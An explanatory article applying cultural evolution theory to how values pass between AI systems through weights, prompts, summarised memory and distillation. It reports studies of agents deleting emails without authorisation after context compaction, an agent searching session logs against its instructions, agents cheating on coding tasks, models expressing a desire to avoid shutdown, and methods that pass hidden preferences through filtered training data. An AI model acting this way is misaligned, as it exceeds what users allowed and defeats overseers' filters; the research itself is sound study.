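# Cultural evolution theory applied to the transmission of values among AI systems

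## What cultural evolution theory claims, and what its terms mean for AI systems

Cultural evolution theory studies how socially learned information changes over time in a population, using concepts and mathematics that biologists first developed for genes. The field defines culture broadly. Mesoudi's *Cultural Evolution* (2024) includes beliefs, skills, norms, languages, the rules of institutions and anything else that people learn from one another. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd define culture as "information capable of affecting individuals' behavior" that individuals acquire from other members of their species through teaching, imitation or other social learning. This definition is fairly typical of the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007). A cultural trait is one piece of such information, such as a word, a way of tying a knot or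 a conviction about lying.

Most of the theory rests on four terms: variation, transmission, selection and drift. A population of singers can illustrate all of them. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) places each singer's style on a scale from predictable (few pitches, repeated phrases) to unpredictable (many pitches, hardly any repetition). Variation is the spread of styles along that scale. Transmission occurs when younger singers acquire a style by listening to older ones. If singers of simple songs attract more learners than singers of elaborate songs, selection favors simplicity. Drift is change through luck. For example, the only two masters of an elaborate style in a small village may die before anyone has learned from them, and the style disappears although nobody disliked it. In a large population, such accidents mostly cancel out.

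Charles Darwin thought that words compete and that the shorter, easier ones win. The modern theory dates from 1981, when Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, borrowed mutation, selection and random drift from biology and built mathematical models of learning from parents, teachers and peers. They used the history of surnames as an example of drift. Boyd and Richerson, in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985, reprinted 1988), used the methods of population biology to study how genes and culture affect each other. The six essays in the anthropologist Dan Sperber's book *Explaining Culture* argue for what he calls an epidemiology of representations (Sperber 1996, *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture*). In his view, people seldom copy what they have heard; they rebuild it, which pulls ideas towards certain stable forms, or attractors. Researchers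 still dispute how much of culture this explains.

Critics also dispute the analogy with biology as a whole. Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, hold that nothing in culture corresponds to reproduction or natural selection. Defenders have replied by separating modest versions of the theory from more demanding ones. The most modest version only explains how the frequencies of traits change over time. A stronger version adds selection. The most demanding version requires replicators, which are items that cause copies of themselves to be made, as in Richard Dawkins's 1976 account of memes. Few researchers in the field believe that cultural replicators are common. Most of what follows about AI systems needs only the modest versions.

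### The Price equation

Around 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any evolutionary change into two parts. Give each member of a population a number z for the trait in question, and let w be the number of copies, or learners, that the member leaves in the next generation. Write Z for the average of z and W for the average of w. Finally, let Δz be the difference between a member's own trait and the average trait of its copies. Then:

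ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

The derivation starts with the new average, which is the sum of w × (z + Δz) over all members, divided by the sum of w. Subtracting the old average, Z, turns the part that contains z alone into the covariance of w and z divided by W, and leaves the part that contains Δz unchanged.

The first term, selection, is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies. The second, transmission, is the average change during copying, weighted by the number of copies each member leaves. *Price's equation made clear* classes change that comes from shifts in the frequencies of things as selection and all other change as transmission, so transmission includes both slips of memory and deliberate improvements.

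Suppose that 20 of 100 AI agents hold some value (z = 1) and 80 do not (z = 0), so that Z is 0.20. Each holder leaves two copies and each non-holder leaves one. The next generation has 120 agents, 40 of them copies of holders, so the share holding the value rises to 40/120, or 0.333. In the equation, W is 1.2 and the covariance is 0.16, which gives a selection term of 0.133. If 10% of the holders' copies then lose the value, 36 of the 120 agents still hold it, and the share is 0.30. The transmission term is −0.033. Without weighting by copying success it would be −0.02, and the two terms would not add up to the actual change of 0.10.

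With the same invented numbers, a loss rate of 40% would keep the share at 0.20 even though holders leave twice as many copies. At any higher rate, the share would fall even though selection favoured the value. If the loss rate stayed at 10% every generation, the share would rise until it settled at 0.80, where losses in copying cancel the advantage. The 0.80 figure assumes that the rates stay constant. The Price equation is an identity that describes a change that has already happened, so it cannot predict the next change without an added assumption of this kind.

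It helps identify why a value's share changed. A rise from 0.20 to 0.30 can result from selection for the value, but it would also occur without selection if every agent left one copy and an eighth of the non-holders' copies acquired the value in the process. Nettle illustrates this with a simulation of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which every learner has five teachers. In one run, learners prefer simple songs. In another, they choose teachers at random but simplify the songs a little as they learn. In a third, they prefer virtuosos with elaborate songs but fail to reproduce the difficult parts. Average complexity falls in almost the same way in all three runs, although selection favours complex songs in the third.

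For genes the transmission term is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA the same way whatever it encodes. People usually change what they copy in ways that depend on its content, so a consistent direction of change is poor evidence of selection in culture. Experimenters can separate the terms by switching one of them off. Nettle cites one study in which the public chose among computer-generated tunes, so that only selection could act, and another in which rhythms passed along chains of people, with one successor each, so that only transmission could. In both, the music moved towards features that recur in human traditions. Luck is harder to remove, because the covariance is positive even if holders of a value happen to leave more copies for reasons unconnected with it. An observer therefore needs repeated runs to tell drift from a real advantage.

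### Where an AI system's values reside

Applying cultural evolution theory to AI systems requires knowing where the trait is. An AI system's value is a stable disposition to favour some outcomes or conduct over others, inferred from its behaviour across many situations. This definition implies nothing about inner experience. A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to calculate which piece of text comes next. The model acquires its dispositions in stages.

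In pretraining, developers adjust a model's weights until it predicts a very large body of text well. Most of that text records what people have written to one another, so the model learns their habits of argument and common moral views along with the grammar. This is social learning in the theory's sense. In post-training, developers adjust the weights again, towards the conduct they want. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways of putting chosen values into a model: careful selection of the training data, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and fine-tuning on written "constitutional" rules. With human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The paper likens these people to teachers who pick the best of their students' solutions. It also reports unintended results, including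 chatbots that expressed a stronger desire to avoid shutdown, and it judged in 2023 that the merits of the three methods were still poorly understood.

Some learning has no social source. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, reached a superhuman level in three days by playing 4.9 million games against itself, without learning from any human games. Developers now train language models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. A disposition that a model develops this way is not a cultural trait until another learner acquires it from the model.

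The last stage changes no weights. An agent, meaning a running instance of a model, reads a context before it acts. This context contains instructions from the developer or the customer, messages from people or other agents, and perhaps memory files that an earlier instance wrote. Any of these can change how the agent tends to behave for as long as the text stays in its context.

An AI value can therefore be stored in several places, which affect how it spreads. Every agent that runs a model shares the values in its weights. A value in training data takes effect only if a model learns it, as when a model trained on essays praising candour becomes candid. A value in instructions reaches every agent that works under them. A memory file outlasts the session in which an agent wrote it, while a message affects its reader and is then lost unless someone passes it on. A trait is weight-borne if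 it is stored in the weights and context-borne if it depends on what the agent reads. An observer may not be able to tell which it is from behaviour alone, because an agent's caution may come from training or from a line in its instructions. The obvious test is to remove the line and run the agent again.

Such dispositions may not count as values. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) treats the cultural patterns in language models' output as regularities that come from training and deployment, which people can interpret but which are internally unstable, and rejects describing them as internalised beliefs or values. The definition above does not require internalisation, but it does require stability, so a single answer that follows an instruction does not qualify.

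### Individuals, parents and generations

To apply the Price equation, someone has to decide who belongs to the population, who learned from whom, and where one generation ends. Nettle states that influence must run one way, from ancestor to descendant, and that an observer must be able to say which descendants each ancestor influenced and how strongly. Otherwise copying success has no definite value. Ordinary human conversation often meets neither condition. One person suggests a theory, a second drafts a paper on it, the first reads the draft and wants a revision, and soon neither is the ancestor of the other's opinion. The number of parents also varies. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from William Wimsatt, belief in God may come from a single evangelist, from two parents or from a whole community. Nettle repeats the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark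 on such cases that having too many parents amounts to having none.

A further difficulty with AI systems is that the measured frequency of a trait depends on whether one counts agents or models. Suppose a company runs 900 agents on a model whose weights dispose it to caution and 100 on a model without that disposition. The share of caution is 0.90 among agents and 0.50 among models. If the company moves 400 agents from the first model to the second, the share among agents drops to 0.50, although neither model has learned anything and the share among models is unchanged.

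Whether to count agents or models depends on whether a trait is carried in the weights or in the context. Nine hundred cautious people would have become cautious through roughly 900 separate histories of learning, whereas the 900 agents all got their caution from the training of one model. This matters for drift because chance averages out over independent acts of copying. For a trait carried in the weights, a thousand agents on two models therefore behave like a population of two. For a trait carried in the context, the agent is the natural unit, because each agent can read something different.

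Two recent models define individuals and generations differently. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), the individuals are programs. A parent program proposes descendant programs, and its fitness is the computing resources that humans allocate to those descendants. Humans therefore control which programs run, but not what those programs design. Each program has exactly one parent, so generations can be counted along the branches of a tree. Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out communication between AIs, which means nothing can spread from one branch to another. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), the individuals are agents, and the boundary between generations can represent the moment when a provider gives underperforming agents a new prompting strategy or a new base model.

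One can also track the text and ignore its readers. Nettle considers this for songs, treating each performance as an individual and earlier performances as its parents. Later performances cannot influence earlier ones, which avoids the problem of two-way influence, and the singers become the environment in which songs do well or badly. Successive versions of a prompt or a memory file fit this scheme well. Pretraining does not, because hundreds of billions of words may have contributed to one disposition, which is Godfrey-Smith's case of too many parents. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, again has an identifiable teacher.

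One workable convention defines "individual", "parent" and "generation" according to what carries the trait. For a trait carried in weights, the individual is the model, its parents are the models whose weights or outputs went into its training, and a generation is a training run. For a trait carried in context, the individual is the agent, the parent is whoever wrote the text it read, and a generation is one act of writing and reading. This divides a long exchange between two agents into single messages, each with a date and an author. Operators who keep logs have a better record of the links between writers and readers than researchers studying human conversation usually get, though a log proves only that an agent received a message, not that the message affected it.

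### The "machine culture" framework

Brinkmann and colleagues made the best-known attempt to extend the theory to machines. They define machine culture as "culture mediated or generated by machines", which covers both systems that recommend songs and programs that compose them. Their definition of culture differs slightly from Richerson and Boyd's. It refers to information acquired from "other individuals" without mentioning species, so a machine can be either the source or the recipient.

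They claim that machines now alter all three parts of the framework at once. Their main example for variation is AlphaGo, the Go program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that human players found bizarre. Professional players' decisions had hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved abruptly. Players adopted some of the program's moves and also invented moves unlike either the program's or their own earlier ones. This is the firmest evidence in the article because it compares behaviour before and after AlphaGo. However, the quality of the decisions was measured with a program related to AlphaGo Zero, so some of the improvement may be closer agreement with machines.

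On transmission, the article describes chatbots as a store of knowledge that can also teach, and that passes on biases in its training data, such as assumptions about the sex of nurses and doctors. It describes selection at three levels. Machines select what people see and whom they learn from; people select among machines and shape their behaviour through feedback; and people and machines compete with each other in many kinds of work. The article lists the possible effects in a table of "tentative conjectures", paraphrased here.

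| Process | What machines can do | Conjectured effect on culture |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Learn at unprecedented scale and speed | Solutions foreign to human culture |
| Variation | Use models of superhuman complexity | Solutions that no human collective would reach |
| Variation | Draw on very broad and deep knowledge | Combinations beyond the human horizon |
| Variation | Create with some autonomy | More human participation in creative work, or less |
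| Transmission | Preserve and present documented knowledge | Easier retrieval and more faithful transmission |
| Transmission | Reproduce human biases | Stronger or weaker biases, possible cultural erosion |
| Transmission | Process evidence faster | Knowledge passed on in less condensed form |
| Transmission | Complement human cognition | More capacity to keep diverse artefacts alive |
| Selection | Recommend social ties | Altered networks, with more or fewer chance encounters |
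| Selection | Rank and filter content | Altered exposure, and incentives for clickbait |
| Selection | Adapt to human feedback | Alignment with human goals, with side effects such as very believable myths |
| Selection | Learn from machine-made content | Selection of such content as the main driver of cultural evolution |
| Selection | Adapt to market and social demand | Appealing applications of uneven benefit to people |
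| Selection | Compete with people in cultural production | Separate niches for people and machines |

Nearly every row is about what happens to human culture. Only one, on machines that learn from machine-made content, covers transmission from machine to machine. Later work using the framework has mostly kept that emphasis on human culture. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Machine Culture* focuses on groups of humans and AI systems, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the three processes to AI's influence on human social behaviour, and *Technohybridism* (2026) is about machine-generated language that people and institutions then select. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) goes further, describing AI systems as developing their own cultural trajectories, which may diverge from human ones.

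Applying the theory to values that pass between AI systems needs its own argument, and *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* supplies part of one. It argues that a population of deployed agents meets the conditions for evolution by natural selection, because the agents vary with their base models and prompts, they exchange information in language, and users and companies will favour the ones that do their tasks better. But those conditions concern behaviour in general, and meeting them does not show that any particular value has passed from one system to another.

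Two models may share a value because both learned it from the same human writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a guest who eats a slice of Victoria sponge and bakes a very similar cake the next day. The guest already knew how to make one, and the slice was only a reminder. Similarly, an agent that becomes candid after reading a candid message may already have had that disposition in its weights. To rule that out, an experimenter has to start with a value that the receiving system demonstrably lacks and compare that system with an identical one that never gets the message.

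## How faithfully AI systems copy: weights, files and paraphrase

People usually alter what they copy, sometimes because they misperceive or misunderstand it, as Brinkmann and colleagues point out. Computers can copy a model's weights and an agent's written instructions exactly, because both are files. But agents also pass on information as people do, by restating it in new words. How long a value lasts among AI systems therefore depends heavily on how they copy it.

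The table ranks four channels by copying fidelity, the probability that a trait survives one act of transmission unchanged.

| Channel | What one act of copying does to a trait |
|---|---|
| Identical weights | Passes on every disposition in the weights, including any that nobody has noticed |
| Compressed or fine-tuned weights | Compression rounds the numbers and may shift any disposition a little; fine-tuning, a further round of training, moves some on purpose and others by accident |
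| Files and prompts copied verbatim | Passes on the text exactly, though its effect depends on which model reads it and what else is in the context |
| Text that an agent summarises or rewrites | Produces a new text, which may weaken, alter or omit the trait |

Part of this ranking is a judgement. Fine-tuning aimed at a particular value can erase it in one step, so a fine-tuned model should sometimes rank below a copied file. The evidence is better for the gap between copied and rewritten text, and most of it comes from compaction, a routine step in running agents. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent's context nears that limit, the software around the agent usually has a model summarise the earlier text and then deletes the original.

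In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents the same company rules through four channels and then compacted their contexts by summarizing them. Violations did not increase when a rule was in the system message, a block of instructions that the software carried over intact. The other three channels went through the summary, and violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's standing instruction, by 45 when it was in a memory entry and by 33 when it was in a tool's output. Text therefore loses information when a model regenerates it, not when software copies it intact. Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in an early experiment, *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, in which models passed stories to one another. Later versions stayed close to the first only when the models were instructed to repeat the story.

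### Survival over many steps

Suppose that each act of copying loses a trait with probability e, that the losses are independent, and that a lost trait never returns. The trait then survives n steps with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 5%, about 60% of traits remain after 10 steps and 36% after 20. If e is 1%, about 82% remain after 20 steps. Exact copying preserves all of them, however long the chain.

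Real summaries follow this curve only loosely. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild programs under three rules against cheating, which the agents saw only once, at the start. The first summary lacked an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. If the error rate had stayed constant from the first summary, an average of 2.92 rules would have been missing by the tenth. The most likely reason for the slower loss is that the average combines very different models. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 rules on average, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51. When some lines of descent lose a trait almost at once and others hardly lose it at all, average retention drops steeply and then flattens, so a single error rate describes neither group.

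Lost traits also sometimes come back. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tracked ten facts through repeated summaries of a coding agent's work. In the run that relied on summaries alone, only two summaries contained all ten facts, and both came after one of the agent's own file searches accidentally brought the facts back into its context. The facts were gone again one summary later. Near the end, the agent searched the saved logs of its session and copied the facts out, although its instructions forbade this. It could do so only because an exact copy still existed. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that memory systems with such raw copies will stay accurate over many rounds. It also predicts that errors in systems that keep only summaries will grow faster than the number of rounds, because a stored mistake influences what the agent looks up for its next summary. That prediction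 concerns errors in the finished task, so the counts of missing rules do not test it.

### What agents lose when they summarise and rewrite

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, a scripted message asked it to continue, without authorising any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had omitted the condition in 28 of those sessions, and in another 47 where the agent deleted nothing. When the experimenters restated the condition after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Some summaries had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, which may explain why restating the condition did not prevent every deletion.

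Chen found a similar pattern in seven models. None broke a rule that was still in its context, but after one compaction the overall violation rate was 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. Agents running GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when they worked from a GLM summary and in 53% when they worked from a DeepSeek one. Each pairing had only 15 runs, but the difference is large. When Chen cut the space for the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%.

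Estimates of the average loss vary widely. Wang and colleagues planted constraints in long contexts, many of them stitched together from unrelated conversations, and found that the summarising methods they tested kept 17% of the constraints. Salle and colleagues found that, in 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, the next summary kept 81% of the users' constraints. The real sessions are better evidence about ordinary use, although language models did the grading and a second judge put the loss at 24.5% rather than 19%. Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from differences in the kind of constraint. In the real sessions, summaries lost 6% of the statements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what is needed to continue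 the task, and an agent can continue without its restrictions. Values mostly concern how to act, so a value that exists only in the context is among the items most likely to be lost.

A missing rule does not always explain misconduct. In the rebuilding task, agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to write it down again.

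These studies addressed the problem by copying the rules instead of rewriting them. Wang and colleagues extracted the constraints, stored them separately and attached them to each summary, which raised retention above 90%. Chen reinserted the rules after every compaction, and violations returned to zero.

Summaries can omit things without distorting them. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test in which a model compressed 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length. It then answered 8 of 20 questions about them correctly and said it did not know the other 12 answers. Long-term memory that agents repeatedly rewrite is less accurate. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) give the example of a woman who hoped to found a sports academy but was recorded in memory as already building it. With the model Gemma, changes like this, which turn a plan or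 possibility into a fact or the reverse, affected 16% of memories when the model first extracted them and 78% after four rounds of rewriting. Liu and Zhao call the trend descriptive because other conditions also changed between rounds. A value held with reservations, such as "usually" or "unless the user objects", could change in the same way.

Rewriting can also damage skills. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without any memory. They let it update a file of lessons after each puzzle, with access to the correct solutions. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. Performance did not fall when the model wrote the file in one pass over all the solutions, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline. Rewriting removed the conditions under which lessons applied,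 and the model then used them on the wrong puzzles. In other tests, agents that kept raw records of past attempts did about as well as agents with distilled lessons, or better.

These experiments all measure how accurately instructions, facts or skills are copied. None measures the copying of a value in the full sense of a disposition that holds across many situations, so their error rates apply only to a value's written form.

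### Identical weights, different conduct

Summarizing a model's context, known as compaction, does not change its weights, and dispositions in the weights largely survive it. Chen compared arbitrary company rules, such as a ban on emails to outside addresses, with safety norms that models have often learned in training, such as refusing to disclose a customer's social security number. After compaction, violations rose by 50 points for the company rules and by 6 for the safety norms.

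Exact copies of the weights can nevertheless behave differently. A model's output depends on its weights and its context together, and many of its dispositions are conditional: terse with one kind of request, expansive with another. Copying the weights copies all of these conditional dispositions, and the context then determines which of them show. (Most systems also pick words partly at random, so even identical contexts can produce different answers.)

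In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user with traits such as impatience or being careful with money, then set tasks to which those traits were irrelevant. The memories still degraded the settings that agents chose for their tools, at rates between 0.38 and 0.83 across eight models, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. Each model had the same weights in both conditions.

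Undoing the effects of an edit to an agent's description of itself may require restoring everything the agent reads. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a preliminary run with two models in which experimenters edited the agent's self-description, let it accumulate memories, and then restored the original description. With the memories still in place, both models' answers remained about as far from the starting point as they had been before the restoration. The measures compare the wording and general meaning of answers, so they do not show that any value shifted.

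### What exact copying does to selection and drift

In the Price equation, exact copying makes the transmission term zero. The selection term is also zero when all members of the population have the same trait value, however unequally they multiply. If a company runs 1,000 agents on one model and gives the most productive of them ten times as many successors, the weights don't change, because the successors inherit the same weights that all the agents already had.

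When several models compete, exact copying speeds up selection at first and then nearly stops it. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 agents held a value, and each left twice as many copies as an agent without it. A 10% copying loss capped the holders' share at 0.80. Without any loss, the ratio of holders to non-holders doubles every generation, so the share passes 0.88 after five generations and 0.99 after ten. Almost no variation is then left for selection to act on until a developer trains a new model.

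Drift depends on the effective population size, roughly the number of members that chance affects independently. The simulation in *Effective population size and cultural evolution* shows that, for human traits, this number can differ from both the head count and the number of teachers. Statisticians use a similar correction for samples whose members resemble one another. If any two of N agents have correlation r, the sample is equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent agents. For a trait fixed by shared weights, r is 1, so 1,000 agents on one model count as one. If, for illustration, differences in context lowered r to 0.1, the same agents would be equivalent to about 10.

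Agents running on the same model have the same weights, so selection among them can act only on differences in the traits carried in their context. Agents may rewrite these traits as they pass them on.

### Henrich's model of imperfect copying

Copying errors destroy traits, but they also produce new variants, some of them better. Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) builds a model on this fact to explain changes in Tasmanian technology. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The islanders afterwards appear to have lost bone tools, warm clothing and perhaps fishing, while their stone tools improved slightly. By the time Europeans arrived, their toolkit had about 24 items.

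In the model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. The typical copy falls short by an amount a, the copying loss. Copies also scatter, with a spread b, so a few learners surpass their teacher. Henrich draws the results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its average lies 0.577b above its peak, and the best of N draws exceeds the average draw by b ln N. When everyone copies that best individual, the average therefore gains b ln N, loses a and recovers 0.577b:

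mean change = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Skill accumulates if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(a/b − 0.577). For example, a hard skill with a/b = 7 needs about 616 learners. Its average level rises by 0.26b per generation with 800 learners and falls by 0.43b with 400. An easier skill with a/b = 5 needs about 83 learners, so it would survive in both populations. This fits the persistence of simple stone tools in Tasmania.

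If a is zero but copies still vary, the threshold drops below one person and skill grows in a population of any size. Even a lone learner would gain 0.577b per generation, a side effect of the long upper tail of the distribution. Perfect replication, as Henrich notes, sets b to zero as well, so everyone reaches the level of the best individual in one generation and then progress stops. *Model 9*, an online tutorial on Henrich's model, remarks that perfect copying would make the model neither very interesting nor realistic. But AI agents are copied perfectly when a company moves them all to its best AI model. Copying then preserves that model's abilities indefinitely but does not improve them, so any gain has to come from further training or from the context.

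Critics dispute the link with population size. Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, objected that Henrich's learners can observe the whole population. When Baldini gave them realistically small networks, population size had little effect on average skill under a wide range of conditions, and network size and the error rate usually mattered more. Others object that the result depends on the Gumbel distribution and on learners who reliably pick the best teacher. With a normal distribution, the advantage of the best of N grows only with about the square root of ln N. Archaeologists also disagree about how well population size explains the archaeological record. Defenders reply that some tests measured population size instead of how many people could learn from one another.

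Baldini's objection matters for AI agents because N in the model is better read as the number of versions a learner can choose from than as the number of agents running. An agent that keeps rewriting a single memory file has an N of 1, however many other agents there are. The ln N term is then zero, so the file gets worse whenever a exceeds 0.577b. This is one possible explanation for the decline that Zhang and colleagues measured. Writing several versions and keeping the best would raise N, but only if someone can tell which is best. A test can determine this for a puzzle-solving skill, but there may be no agreed scale for ranking versions of a value. Without one, copying still causes losses, and choosing the best version can't offset them.

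## How traits pass when one model trains on another's output

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's output. It passes on traits without copying the teacher's weights or instructions. Developers use it mainly to build smaller or cheaper models.

### Distillation step by step

To trace a particular trait, experimenters first give it to the teacher through a line in its instructions or through fine-tuning. The teacher then answers thousands of prompts, and a filter discards answers that are malformed or that reveal the trait. For each remaining prompt, the student assigns a probability to every possible next word, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the teacher's answer more probable. The training data does not include the teacher's instructions. Finally, the experimenters question the student and compare it with a control student trained the same way on text from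 a teacher without the trait.

Many traits are visible in the text a teacher model writes. A polite teacher writes polite answers, which any student can learn from and a filter can find. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that leave much less to find. In one, "phantom transfer", a teacher is instructed to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, and then answers ordinary requests. Fixed rules and a language model that knows the preference remove every answer that seems to hint at it. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, even if they come from a different model family than the teacher. Follow-up work found that people and language models could often still identify the preference by reading the data, so the trait was faintly visible.

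The other method, logit-linear selection, needs no new text. An experimenter takes an existing set of answer pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. They keep the pairs for which an instruction describing a trait most increases how strongly the teacher favors the preferred answer over the rejected one. Students trained on those pairs can acquire the trait, although nobody wrote any of the text to express it.

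### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through text unrelated to that trait. They published a version in *Nature* in 2026. In their best-known experiment, a teacher model instructed to love owls continued lists of numbers, and a filter rejected any answer that contained anything else. The filter removed 23% to 38% of the answers, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Student models trained on 10,000 of the remaining lists developed the teacher's preference. Cloud and colleagues also ran experiments with code and written-out reasoning as the training text, and with misalignment, a broad tendency towards harmful conduct, as the trait. Misalignment is closer to a value than a favourite animal is, but nearly all later experiments involve animals or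 other simple preferences.

The effect was strong and consistent in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model with public weights, it appeared for only some animals. OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used, so later researchers have had to use models like Qwen.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) replicated the effect in Qwen but found that it was uneven. The effect was largest for politicians. The Qwen control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured Trump named him in about 78%. For three animals the effect reversed, so that students trained on an elephant-loving teacher's numbers, for example, became less likely to name an elephant. Lists of chess moves transmitted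 preferences less well than numbers did, and the Ministral model showed almost no effect. In the Qwen animal experiments, training also made the answers worse in general. Only about half named a single animal as requested, compared with 99% for the control. Some of the measured change therefore comes from this general damage, though the damage alone would not favour the teacher's animal.

### Why the base model matters

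In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a trait passed only between models that shared a base, meaning the model from which both descend, or that behaved very similarly. They also proved a theorem about this. A simple version assumes that the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, which changed its weights by a vector d. On any input, its output then differs from the base model's by roughly Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. A student that starts from the same base and reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's will change its own weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between the two changes is

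d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The teacher's step d reduced the teacher's own training loss, so a small enough step by the student cannot increase that loss. This holds for any input, including lists of numbers. If the student started from different weights, its J would differ from the teacher's, and the overlap could be negative.

The theorem guarantees only the direction of the change. The overlap may be tiny or zero, and real training takes many steps. The theorem also does not directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from an instruction, because the instruction does not change the teacher's weights.

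Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of how a teacher model can pass a preference to students trained on numbers it wrote. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. They measured the average difference that an instruction to love cats makes to these activations. This difference is called a steering vector, and adding it to the activations of a model without the instruction makes that model favour cats. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. Students whose teacher kept the vector developed a similar one during training, and cancelling it removed more than half of their preference for cats. Preferences whose instructions produced weak steering vectors, such as those for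 raccoons and frogs, did not pass on at all.

Adding the vector makes a model talk about cats, but it also slightly alters unrelated choices, such as the next digit in a list. The filter removes the talk of cats but leaves the altered digits. A student built on the same base model can learn to reproduce those digits by developing the same vector, and so acquire the preference for cats. A student built on a different base model represents cats differently, so learning the same digits does not lead it to develop its own vector for cats.

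However, a shared base is unnecessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. They counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
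|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer is well above chance in every row, but it is far stronger within one model. The gap was smaller in OLMo, where the median gain was 9.6 points within one model and 2.5 between models that differed in both starting weights and training data. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so ordinary distillation may produce less transfer.

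The advantage of a shared base model largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from text the teacher had written. A preference for bears then passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. This channel is less hidden because the teacher's probabilities included one for the word "bear", even though the training text mentioned no bears. Tang and colleagues tested a version that uses only the teacher's most likely words. When they excluded animal names, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from the smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

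Tang and colleagues also found that teaching and learning are separate abilities. One early version of Pythia passed its preference to later versions more strongly than to itself. In the experiments with probabilities, the smallest Pythia model influenced every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. Transfer from model A to model B therefore poorly predicts transfer from B to A.

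### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments train the student with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is scaled and added to it, so the model uses W + (α/r)BA. The constant α sets the strength of this addition, and its rank, r, is the number of independent directions in which it can change W.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on LoRA. They varied the rank, the instructions present during training and testing, and the randomness of the teacher's output, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3. As rank increased, transfer rose and then fell, peaking at rank 8 for cats and at 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. Transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

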